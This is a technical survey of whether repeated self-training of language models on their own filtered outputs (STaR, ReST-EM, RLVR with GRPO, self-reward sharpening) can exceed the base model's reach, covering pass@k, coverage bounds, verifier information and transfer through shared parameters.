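# Whether repeated self-training can take a model beyond its human training data

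## What self-training is and what it would mean to leave the human data

Self-training means training a model on its own outputs, after a filter has picked out the good ones or a score has ranked them. In language models it follows pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict text that people mostly wrote. Because expert human writing is scarce and expensive, developers now rely heavily on self-training to improve their systems in mathematics and programming. Some researchers hold that self-training only makes the base model's better answers more frequent, while others hold that it produces solutions the base model could not reach. Which view is right affects how capable a system that starts from human examples can become.

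### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats the computation. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

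For a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Someone who asks it the same question a thousand times may get a thousand different answers, some right and some wrong. Any particular long answer is very unlikely. For example, an answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.8, appears about once in 10^29 draws. The question may still be easy for the model, because a correct solution can be worded in an enormous number of ways. The chance that a sampled answer is correct is the combined probability of all the correct answers, written p below.

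### The loop, from STaR to RLVR

Self-training changes this distribution in a cycle. The model samples answers to a set of problems, a check or score separates good answers from bad ones, and training makes the good ones more likely. The training is iterated when the improved model generates the next round of answers. The check may be a verifier, which tests answers automatically using, for example, unit tests for a program, a known result or a proof checker. The score may be a self-reward, which the model gives its own outputs with no outside check.

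Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to step-by-step reasoning in *STaR*. They showed GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, a handful of worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and began again with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. The loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because unsolved problems supply no training examples. This difficulty recurs throughout the subject. Their remedy, which works only when someone already has the correct answer, was to show the model that answer as a hint, collect the reasoning it then produced, and delete the hint from the training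 example.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to larger models, Google's PaLM 2 family, and called it ReST-EM. In each round, they sampled many answers per problem, discarded those that failed a right-or-wrong check, and fine-tuned the original base model on the rest. The training sets held 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. Models trained on the filtered samples improved much more than models trained on human-written solutions, although the improvement faded after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models began to overfit the small set of problems. The "human data" in the title refers to the human-written solutions. People still supplied the problems, the means of checking answers and most of the text the base model was trained on.

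STaR and ReST-EM both separate a long sampling phase from a training phase. Most current work uses reinforcement learning, which updates the model after each batch and samples the next batch from the updated model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the version in which the reward is a verifier's verdict. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had usually relied on a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The RLVR objective in *Tulu 3* rewards a higher average verdict and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

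The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Most RLVR systems have since adopted it, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). The model produces a group of complete answers, or rollouts, to each problem (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts that score above zero, lowers it for those below, and limits the incentive to change the model much in a single update. The groups are large because a rollout's weight depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* scored rollouts with a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting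 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the RLVR form, in which a verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0.

Suppose 4 of the 64 rollouts are correct. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so each correct rollout gets a weight of roughly +3.9 and each wrong one roughly −0.26. A rare success therefore counts far more than a single failure. But if all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. Zelikman and colleagues ran into the same stall with an older algorithm.

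### Three meanings of "beyond the human data"

People who argue about whether a model can leave its human data often run together three different questions.

One question is whether the output appeared in the data. Novelty in this sense is easy to achieve. There are about 8 × 10^23 ways to pair two twelve-digit numbers, so hardly any of their sums can have appeared in print, and a model that adds such numbers correctly writes something new nearly every time. This kind of novelty matters mainly to people who design tests, since a model may have memorised old solutions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a model trained on public code from GitHub. They wrote 164 programming problems by hand because public repositories already held solutions to many existing ones. Codex solved 28.8% of the new problems with one sample each,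 without self-training in the sense used here.

A different question is whether the base model could produce the output at all. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives any probability above zero. Taken literally, the question of whether self-training could take a model outside its base model's support is nearly empty. The softmax raises e to a finite power, so every token has a positive probability at every step, however low its score. An answer's probability is the product of these positive numbers, so every finite answer that the generation rules permit already has positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. That includes a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture, if one exists, along with every garbled version of it.

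The argument is sound but too broad, because it applies equally to an untrained network with random parameters. That network's support is also complete, so pretraining does not enlarge it either. If models could gain ability only by enlarging their exact support, no language model would ever have gained any.

Sampling settings complicate this slightly. Many evaluations use nucleus sampling, which at each step draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. The excluded tokens have probability zero under that setting, and training can bring them back in. Changing the setting can also bring them back, so their return is a poor reason to say that the model has acquired something.

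The remaining question is whether the base model could produce the output within a realistic number of samples. Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible when the total probability of a verified success on it exceeds a chosen threshold. In experiments, they count the questions that a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Similarly, a model's accessible support is the set of outputs, or of solved problems, that it reaches within a stated number of samples. Training can enlarge or shrink this set without changing the exact support. When both models get the same number of samples, a problem that only the trained model solves counts as expansion, and one that only the base model solves counts as shrinkage.

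On this reading, a claim that the base model cannot solve a problem must specify the number of samples, and that number must be practical to draw. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compares base and RLVR-trained models, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts. They treat 128 or 1,024 samples as well within practical limits.

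### Counting attempts with pass@k

The standard measure of reach is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues used it for programs that must pass unit tests, and Yue and colleagues extended it to any task with a verifier. For a single problem the formula is short. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

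pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The values below follow from it. The largest k, 16,384, is also the largest number of samples per question in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

| Probability p that one sample is correct | k = 1 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 | k = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 92.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 22.6% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

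An evaluator who stops at 256 samples will probably record the problem with p = 0.001 as unsolved (the chance of a success is 22.6%), while one who continues to 1,024 will probably record it as solved (64%), even though the model is the same. With p = 0.000001, the chance of a success in 256 samples is about 0.03%, and reaching a 50% chance takes nearly 700,000 samples.

If training raises p to 0.01 on both problems, each has a pass@256 of 92%. The first problem could already be solved with a feasible number of samples, and training reduces that number. The second, which ordinary evaluations would have listed as beyond the model, becomes routine. Training moves probability toward correct answers in both cases, so whether a change counts as "expansion" depends on where p started and how many samples the evaluator allows.

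The formula also applies to training. A group of 64 rollouts has a 6.2% chance of containing at least one success when p = 0.001, and a 0.006% chance when p = 0.000001. The model will almost never earn a reward on the harder problem unless something other than rewards on that problem raises p first.

Over a whole test, pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for each problem, and accuracy on a single sample does not determine it. One model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at k = 1, but at k = 256 the first scores almost 100% and the second still scores 50%. Chen and colleagues found that repeated sampling alone raised Codex's score from 28.8% with one sample to 70.2% with 100. Codex's chance of success varied widely between problems, with per-sample probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on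 three of them.

Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass@k from a larger pool of n samples, of which c are correct. Chen and colleagues recommend using the share of all k-sized subsets of the pool that contain at least one correct answer. This estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average. Putting the observed success rate c/n into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises. For example, if one of 200 samples is correct, half of all subsets of 100 include it, so the unbiased estimate of pass@100 is 50%, while using c/n in the formula gives 39%.

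### The two views

On one view, self-training only sharpens a model, meaning that it shifts probability toward outputs the base model already favours or already produces. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for training a model toward the answers to which it gives the highest self-reward. The model writes every training example in the loop. A verifier can mark an answer right or wrong but cannot supply a solution, so the loop has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves. The loop can raise the frequency of a correct answer from one in a thousand attempts to nine in ten, which saves a great deal of computation, but sampling the base model for long enough would have found the same answer. Repeating the loop does not help much, since each round draws on a narrower selection of the previous round's outputs. On this view, new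 abilities have to come from outside, through more human data or through distillation, which is training on the outputs of a stronger model. The human examples behind the base model would then set an imitation ceiling, an upper limit on how capable the trained system can become.

The opposing view starts from the fact that training changes parameters that all prompts share. Reinforcing a useful step on problems the model sometimes solves also makes that step more likely on problems it has never solved. These gains multiply across the steps of a solution. If a solution needs ten steps, each with probability 0.1, the model finds it about once in ten billion attempts; if each step's probability rises to 0.8, it finds it about once in nine. The improved model then generates the next round of attempts, so problems that earned no reward at first begin to earn some, and the loop can reach solutions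 that no feasible amount of sampling would have drawn from the base model. The verifier also adds information from outside the model about which of its plausible answers are true. Yue and colleagues trace the popularity of this expectation to game-playing programs for Atari and Go, which discovered their own strategies and surpassed human players. If the analogy holds, the human examples determine where the model starts, and how far it improves depends on the problems, the verifier and the computation that developers can provide.

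## Theory of a model that judges its own answers

The theory behind the sharpening view is clearest when there is no verifier and the model's own scores decide which answers to reinforce. Huang and colleagues start by asking why several published methods of this kind improve accuracy, since the data-processing inequality seems to leave no source for the gain. This theorem states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The training loop computes its samples, scores and updated parameters from the base model, random numbers and outside practice problems that come without answers. The trained model should therefore hold no more information about the correct answers than the base model did.

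Information can be available but still take work to use. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them takes a search, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Huang and colleagues propose that language models are in a similar position. Models are often better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one, so training a model on the answers it rates highly can reduce the computation needed to use knowledge it already holds. On this account, the gain is computational and does not violate the data processing inequality.

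### The most probable answer

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(y | x) for the self-reward. The score could be the model's verdict when someone prompts it to grade the answer. For their theorems, Huang and colleagues choose something simpler, the log-probability of the whole answer:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

The logarithm preserves order, so a fully sharpened model always returns the base model's single most probable text.

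Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at every step, may miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Since" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "Since" it chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. After "Let" it writes one particular continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks "Since" and produces an answer one sixth as probable as the most probable one. It is certain to find the most probable answer only when that answer's probability exceeds one half.

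Finding a model's most probable string can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. The proof uses a small model that writes strings of +1s and −1s. The early tokens are fair coin flips that each assign a node of a network to one of two groups. The probability of a later token depends on how many links run between the groups, so the most probable string encodes the split with the most links between them. Finding that split is a classic NP-hard problem, although drawing a string from this model and computing its probability are both easy.

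The theorems concern only how an algorithm can reach answers with high self-reward. They do not establish any link between the most probable answer and the correct one. Huang and colleagues use the name "sharpening mechanism" for the empirical observation that answers with high self-reward tend to do better on the task.

### Two ways to sharpen

SFT-Sharpening (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) draws N answers to each prompt from the base model, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tunes the model on the kept answers. Choosing the best of N can also work without any training, but then the model must generate N answers to every question a user asks. Fine-tuning does the extra sampling once, in advance.

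RLHF-Sharpening uses the reinforcement learning that developers apply to human feedback, with the self-reward in place of people's preferences. It looks for the distribution q that maximizes

(average self-reward under q) − β × KL(q ‖ π)

The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from π. It is the average of log(q/π) over answers drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The positive number β sets the price of moving. The best q has an exact formula:

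q*(y | x) = π(y | x) × exp(r(y | x) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective can be written as β log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ q*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals q*, so q* is the optimum. The formula holds for any reward, including a verifier's verdict.

When the reward r is the log-probability log π, exp(r/β) equals π^(1/β), so q* is proportional to π^(1 + 1/β). As β approaches zero, q* puts all its probability on the most probable answer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) points out that power sampling also draws from q*, without any training.

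### An example with four answers

Suppose the base model can give four answers to a question, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The formula gives the following sharpened distributions.

| Answer | Base model | β = 1 (power 2) | β = 1/3 (power 4) | β = 1/9 (power 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53.3% | 72.3% | 94.6% |
| B | 30% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| C | 20% | 13.3% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
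| D | 10% | 3.3% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |

If A is correct, sharpening raises accuracy from 40% to almost 95%. If B is correct, mild sharpening makes no difference and strong sharpening cuts accuracy from 30% to about 5%. If D is correct, sharpening also makes repeated sampling less likely to find the answer. Sixteen draws include D 81% of the time from the base model but about 4% of the time from the model in the β = 1/3 column, so an evaluator taking 16 samples would probably record that question as shrinkage.

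Repeating the procedure does not correct a model whose most probable answer is wrong. If each round uses the current model's own probabilities as the self-reward, with β = 1, it squares those probabilities and rescales them. Two rounds therefore give the power-4 column, and three give power 8. Squaring never changes the order of the answers, so A stays the most probable after any number of rounds. This holds for the exact optimum on a single prompt. Real training adjusts parameters shared by all prompts, so it may give a different result.

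Tomihari and Sato give the general rule behind the example. The gain in true reward depends on the covariance between the true reward and the self-reward, that is, on whether the answers the model finds more probable are also the better ones. The covariance is taken under the sharpened distribution, so its sign can change as sharpening continues. In the example, B's probability first rises slightly, to about 30.5%, because B is more probable than the model's typical answer. It then falls as A comes to dominate and the typical answer becomes more probable than B.

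The score also applies to complete texts, and one result can be worded in many ways. Suppose the base model reaches the correct result 60% of the time, through ten wordings with probability 6% each, and writes one wrong solution 40% of the time. Squaring these probabilities gives the wrong text a weight of 0.16 and the ten correct texts a combined weight of 0.036, so accuracy falls from 60% to about 18%. A self-reward that adds up the probabilities of all texts with the same final result avoids this problem. A majority vote among samples approximates this reward, and Huang and colleagues tested that version too.

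### Coverage

SFT-Sharpening can stall as STaR does, when the answer it needs never turns up in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this risk with a coverage coefficient:

C = the average over prompts of 1 / π(y* | x)

In this formula, y* is the answer with the highest self-reward. If several answers tie, their probabilities add up. A low coefficient means good coverage. The hardest prompts dominate the average. For example, if y* has probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is 501.

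They then consider any algorithm that can only draw answers from the base model and read off their probabilities, with a fixed number of draws per prompt. In the worst case, it needs at least about

C × log |Π| / ε²

samples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the share of prompts on which it may fail, and |Π| is the number of candidate models it has to choose between. The proof uses prompts with M possible answers, one of which has probability 2/M while the others have about 1/M each. The better answer is nearly invisible until the algorithm happens to draw it, which takes on the order of M attempts.

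SFT-Sharpening needs roughly this many samples as well, so no method under the same restrictions can do much better in the worst case. A variant that stops sampling a prompt once it has drawn a sufficiently probable answer reduces 1/ε² to 1/ε, but it still needs more samples when coverage is poor. The simpler form of RLHF-Sharpening, which compares pairs of answers drawn from the base model, needs both good coverage and a clear gap between the best answer and the runner-up. Without that gap, the two are almost equally probable, and choosing the runner-up barely lowers the average reward.

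*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to repeated rounds and, for a simple class of models, derives a bound in which the influence of the initial coverage decays exponentially from round to round. This can happen because each round makes the next one easier. In the four-answer example, 1/π(A) falls from 2.5 to 1.9 after one round with β = 1 and to 1.4 after two. The paper describes the loop as self-correcting, but the loop corrects only a failure to put enough probability on the model's own preferred answer. The bound offers no protection when that answer is wrong.

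It is unclear how well real models satisfy the coverage condition. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that models often produce a correct answer within a modest number of samples, and they found the same in their own tests. But those correct answers may be worded in many different ways, while the coefficient depends on the probability of the single most probable text or, in a relaxed version, of texts almost as probable. For a long solution, even the most probable text may be too rare to appear in a practical number of samples. The theorems therefore fit short answers better than long chains of reasoning.

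### What exploration bypasses

A more elaborate version of RLHF-Sharpening does not depend on coverage. In each iteration, the algorithm draws one answer from the current model and one from the base model, refits the model to the difference in their self-rewards, and adds an exploration bonus. The number of samples it needs depends instead on the structure of the model class, which determines how much can be inferred about other answers' scores from the score of one answer.

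Huang and colleagues illustrate this with linear softmax models, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, plus a constant. They construct a case where the number of possible answers grows exponentially with d and the best one is at most e² (about 7.4) times as probable as any other. Best-of-N sampling needs exponentially many draws to find the best answer, while the exploring algorithm needs only polynomially many, because the same d weights determine every answer's log-probability. In principle, the log-probabilities of d + 1 suitably different answers are enough to work out the weights, and so to identify the best answer even if it has never been drawn.

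This result challenges the sharpening view. When d is large, the best answer lies far outside the base model's accessible support, yet training makes it the usual output without outside feedback, which is expansion as defined here.

"Bypassing coverage" is still a narrow claim. The algorithm finds an answer that the base model already ranks first, and that answer may be wrong. The data-processing inequality still holds, and the worst-case lower bound probably does too. The algorithm may look up the probability of any answer, which the original framework did not allow, but Huang and colleagues expect that coverage would remain necessary without the extra structure. They also call the linear example quite stylized, since anyone who could read the weights could sharpen the model by multiplying them all by a constant. They did not test the exploring algorithm on a language model, and the linear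 case does not show that a large neural network has enough of the right structure.

### Experiments with best-of-N

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and four models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. The tasks were school arithmetic (GSM8k), harder mathematics (MATH), logic puzzles (ProntoQA) and college-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They sampled up to 50 answers to each of 256 questions per task. They also tested a Llama-2 model fine-tuned for the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24.

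Picking the most probable of several sampled answers beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were more mixed, though every model improved on at least one task and every task had at least one model that improved. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. Correct answers generally had higher log-probabilities than wrong ones, as the theory requires.

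Accuracy sometimes fell as N grew. Llama-3.2-3B was so weak on some tasks that its self-reward was a poor guide to which answers were correct. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8k, accuracy fell because shorter answers tend to have higher probability, so the selection favoured answers that skipped the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, or using majority voting instead, usually gave larger gains than the raw log-probability.

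They then fine-tuned two models on the best of 50 answers, choosing combinations where best-of-N had already looked promising. The figures below are gains in accuracy over the original model with greedy decoding, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Task | Lift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8k | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
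| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

Fine-tuning can store at least part of the benefit of repeated sampling in the model's parameters. The results supporting this come from favourable combinations and from the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) in each run, so they show that the method can work but not how often. Mistral's accuracy dropped sharply at the start, and the model was recovering for about 90% of its training. Best-of-50 is also a mild form of sharpening, far from the optimum that the theorems describe.

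### When the optimum is a bad target

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, got much closer to that optimum by training small models with reinforcement learning, using the base model's log-probability as the only reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 58.3% on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint but fell to 19.6% by the end of training.

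They trace the collapse to answer length. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by at most one, so a model that maximizes log-probability learns to stop early. When they scored answers over a fixed number of tokens and ignored the end marker, the same model peaked at 63.1% and finished at 60.0%. In a run with the larger Qwen3-4B, the self-reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems first improved and then fell steeply. The optimizer worked as intended, so the fault lay in the objective. A model with no outside feedback can't avoid the problem by stopping training at the early peak, because finding that peak requires someone to check accuracy on problems with known answers.

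This evidence counts against raw log-probability more than against self-reward in general. A better score might account for length, for different wordings, or for how well answers to different questions fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) develop the last idea in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They argue that several methods without feedback, including debate between copies of a model, amount to searching for the most compressible set of behaviours, the one in which each part is most predictable from the rest. They prove that this is equivalent to favouring short descriptions. When a pretrained model supplies the prior and only some of the examples have labels, it also optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Their experiments are preliminary. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) also starts from internal consistency. It derives guarantees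 of monotonic improvement by treating self-improvement as an optimization problem constrained to coherent models.

Searching for the most coherent set of answers can correct a model's most probable answer, whereas sharpening one prompt at a time can only make that answer more frequent. Suppose A is the most probable answer to the four-answer question, but the model's answers to a dozen related questions all imply B. The search could then settle on B, using information already in the model. It would still miss mistakes that agree with one another, because they create no conflict to detect.

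## Theory of training with an outside check

A model that scores each answer by its own probability can only strengthen its existing ranking, while a verifier can overturn it. In the four-answer example, one round of self-reward cut D's probability from 10% to 3.3%. If D is correct, a verifier passes only D, and a training round that multiplies D's odds by ten raises its probability from 10% to 53%.

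### What a verdict adds

The data-processing inequality still holds, but training now has one more input, the verdicts of an outside check. In the usual form of RLVR, the reference answer or test suite comes with the task, not from the model (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). The trained model can therefore hold more information about correct answers than the base model did, by at most the amount the verdicts carry.

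That amount depends on how often the model succeeds. If a sampled answer is correct with probability p, a verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit when p is one half and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. When p is one in a million, it is about 0.00002 bits, because the evaluator could have predicted the failure. A million verdicts on such a problem carry about 21 bits in total, and nearly all of that arrives with the single pass.

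A proof checker applies fixed rules, so a perfect reasoner could work out every verdict without it. The checker reliably does a computation that the model might get wrong.

### One stored probability per answer

The clearest limit on RLVR comes from an idealised model that stores a separate probability for every answer to every prompt, like entries in a table. Changing one entry affects the others only because the probabilities for a prompt must add up to one. The formula for the best KL-penalised model applies here with the verdict as the reward. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same number m, leaves the wrong answers alone, and rescales the total to one. If p is the combined probability of the correct answers, one round gives

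new p = m × p / (1 − p + m × p)

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of m in each round and m^t over t rounds.

If p is zero, it stays zero for any m and any number of rounds. Wu and colleagues prove the general version: exact reweighting leaves the support unchanged and preserves the relative frequencies of the correct answers. They also prove that pass@k cannot fall for any k. An idealised model can therefore show expansion but not shrinkage, so any real shrinkage must come from something the idealisation omits. Reweighting can also widen the distribution. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 90%, multiplying the odds of success by nine makes the two equally likely.

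A softmax never produces an exact zero, so in practice the concern is very small probabilities. Suppose a correct answer starts at one in a million and each round multiplies its odds by ten. The last column shows how likely a group of 8 rollouts is to include the answer at each stage.

| Rounds of exact reweighting | Probability of the correct answer | Chance that 8 rollouts include it |
|---|---|---|
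| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 1% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 9% | 53% |
| 6 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 91% | over 99.9% |

Seven rounds are enough to make a one-in-a-million answer routine, but this calculation assumes that training applies the correct verdict to every possible answer, including those that nobody has sampled. A real training run learns only from its rollouts. In the first round, 8 rollouts have about an 8 in a million chance of including the correct answer. Otherwise every rollout fails, the GRPO weights are all zero, and the probability of a correct answer stays at one in a million. The first success takes 125,000 visits to the problem on average, or about 15,600 with 64 rollouts per visit, so in practice the improvement never starts.

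Rarity thus affects the two procedures very differently. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, under exact reweighting, the shortfall in reward remaining after a given number of rounds is at most proportional to the logarithm of the base model's coverage coefficient, defined as before but with an outside reward in place of the self-reward. An answer with probability one in a trillion would need twelve tenfold rounds, compared with six for an answer at one in a million. Finding it by sampling would take a million times as many rollouts.

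### How often training gets no signal

Even on ordinary training problems, groups often give no signal because every rollout receives the same verdict. If each of g rollouts is correct with probability p, this happens with probability p^g + (1 − p)^g, which *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) analyses. With 8 rollouts, more than half of all groups give no signal once p drops below about 8%. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports identical rewards in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps logged during a GRPO run on the MATH dataset, also with 8 rollouts. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These figures include groups in which every answer was correct, so part of the rise may reflect problems that the model had mastered.

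*MInTRL* (2026) formalizes the limit by showing that, with a finite number of rollouts, training behaves as though the reward were zero for every answer too rare to appear. It also analyzes training in which an outside source corrects a few tokens in a rollout. With N ideal corrections, training can reach answers up to (1/ν)^N times rarer, where ν is a number below one that describes how reachable the corrected tokens are for the model. If ν is 0.01, two corrections allow answers up to 10,000 times rarer. The guarantee no longer holds when the corrected answers are so improbable under the model that it can't learn from them reliably.

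Training may still make progress on a problem that an evaluator has recorded as unsolved. Wu and colleagues calculate that after zero successes in 8,192 samples, the 95% upper bound on the probability of success per sample is about 0.00037. At that probability, about one in 43 groups of 64 rollouts would contain a success, which is often enough for learning to begin.

### Theorems on the cost of exploration

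In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) examine whether a better algorithm could avoid waiting for a lucky sample. They count separately how many verdicts the algorithm requests and how many answers it draws from a model. They study linear softmax models, where, unlike in the table, all answers share the same d weights, so a verdict on one answer is evidence about others.

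Earlier algorithms that deliberately seek out informative answers need only on the order of d²/ε² verdicts from the outside check, where ε is the tolerated shortfall in reward. This number doesn't depend on how rarely the base model produces a good answer, but nobody knows how to run these algorithms efficiently.

Foster and colleagues define coverage as the largest factor by which the best KL-penalised model raises the probability of any answer. For example, raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one half is a factor of 500,000. In the hardest cases, when d is large enough, any algorithm must draw about that many answers, unless the KL penalty rules out so large a change or the algorithm requests verdicts on a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. The proof uses a problem with one good answer that the base model rarely produces. An algorithm can search for it by guessing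 parameter settings, whose number grows exponentially with d, or by sampling from the base model until the answer appears.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model but sends a pair to the verifier only when its features differ enough from those already checked. It then estimates the reward from the verdicts and uses further sampling to favour answers with high estimates. Checking fewer pairs helps when verdicts are slow or expensive, as with a formal proof checker. The number of samples it needs still grows with the coverage coefficient.

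Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion for algorithms closer to those in use. They also study a linear model with shared weights. Each prompt has a single correct answer of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. When the base model gives the correct answer probability α, training needs about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

verdicts to bring the error down to ε, leaving out logarithmic factors. The number γ measures how clearly the features separate the right next token from the wrong ones.

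The number of verdicts needed becomes impractically large on prompts where the base model does no better than random guessing, so that α is about 1/k^N. With a vocabulary of k = 32 and answers of N = 128 tokens, k^N is around 10^192. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that receives verdicts only on whole answers can avoid needing this many. Better pretraining does not help in general either, because lifting the base model above random guessing on those prompts takes about as many labelled examples as reaching the target error without reinforcement learning.

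These lower bounds show that there are families of problems on which every algorithm of the kind described fails. They don't show that competition mathematics or programming belongs to such a family. The bounds also assume linear models with fixed features, whereas training a full network can change its features.

### Shared parameters

In the table model, progress on one prompt has no effect on any other. In a neural network all prompts use the same parameters, and a short calculation shows how an update on one answer affects another. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Reinforcing answer a moves the parameters a small distance s along a's gradient, so the log-probability of any other answer b changes by approximately

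s × (gradient of a · gradient of b)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. Answer b may belong to a different prompt, and the model may never have sampled it. The formula follows from ordinary calculus and holds for any network trained in small enough steps, but it doesn't determine whether the inner product is positive or how large it is.

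The expansion view depends on practice on easy problems making the model much better at hard ones. Suppose a solution has six steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.1, so it finds the whole solution once in a million attempts. An easier problem needs only two of those steps. The model solves it in 1% of attempts, and 7.7% of groups of 8 attempts include a success, so training can begin. If practice on such problems raises the probability of each step to 0.5 wherever the step occurs, the model finds the six-step solution in 1.6% of attempts and 12% of groups of 8, often enough to earn rewards on the hard problem itself.

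The arithmetic is certain, but it assumes that a step learned in one problem carries over intact to another, which is a conjecture about real networks. Under standard GRPO, this transfer is the only way a model can improve on a problem whose rollouts all fail. Both *HDPO* (2026) and *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) point out that improvement on such problems comes only indirectly, through the weights they share with problems of intermediate difficulty.

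Sharing parameters doesn't guarantee transfer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu trained a small linear model on synthetic prompts clustered around 32 points. On four of the clusters, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below 10⁻¹². These four made no progress after 4,000 training steps with verdicts on whole answers, although clusters that started with higher probabilities improved. But the design left little room for transfer, because the clusters lay at right angles to one another and so shared few parameters. School algebra and competition algebra presumably overlap much more.

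Transfer can also reduce performance when the inner product is negative. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) found that RLVR on mathematics raised a model's average success at following instructions but reduced the number of instruction prompts on which repeated sampling produced any success. The model could not learn from prompts where it no longer succeeded, since it had nothing to reinforce. The table model excludes this mechanism for shrinkage.

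### Penalties on wrong answers

Failures can also change a model if the training scheme penalises them directly, without subtracting the group's average. In the table model, removing a wrong answer of probability w multiplies the probability of every other answer by 1/(1 − w). If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, removing it makes every other answer ten times as likely. A correct answer with a probability of one in a million would rise to one in 100,000, even if it had never been sampled.

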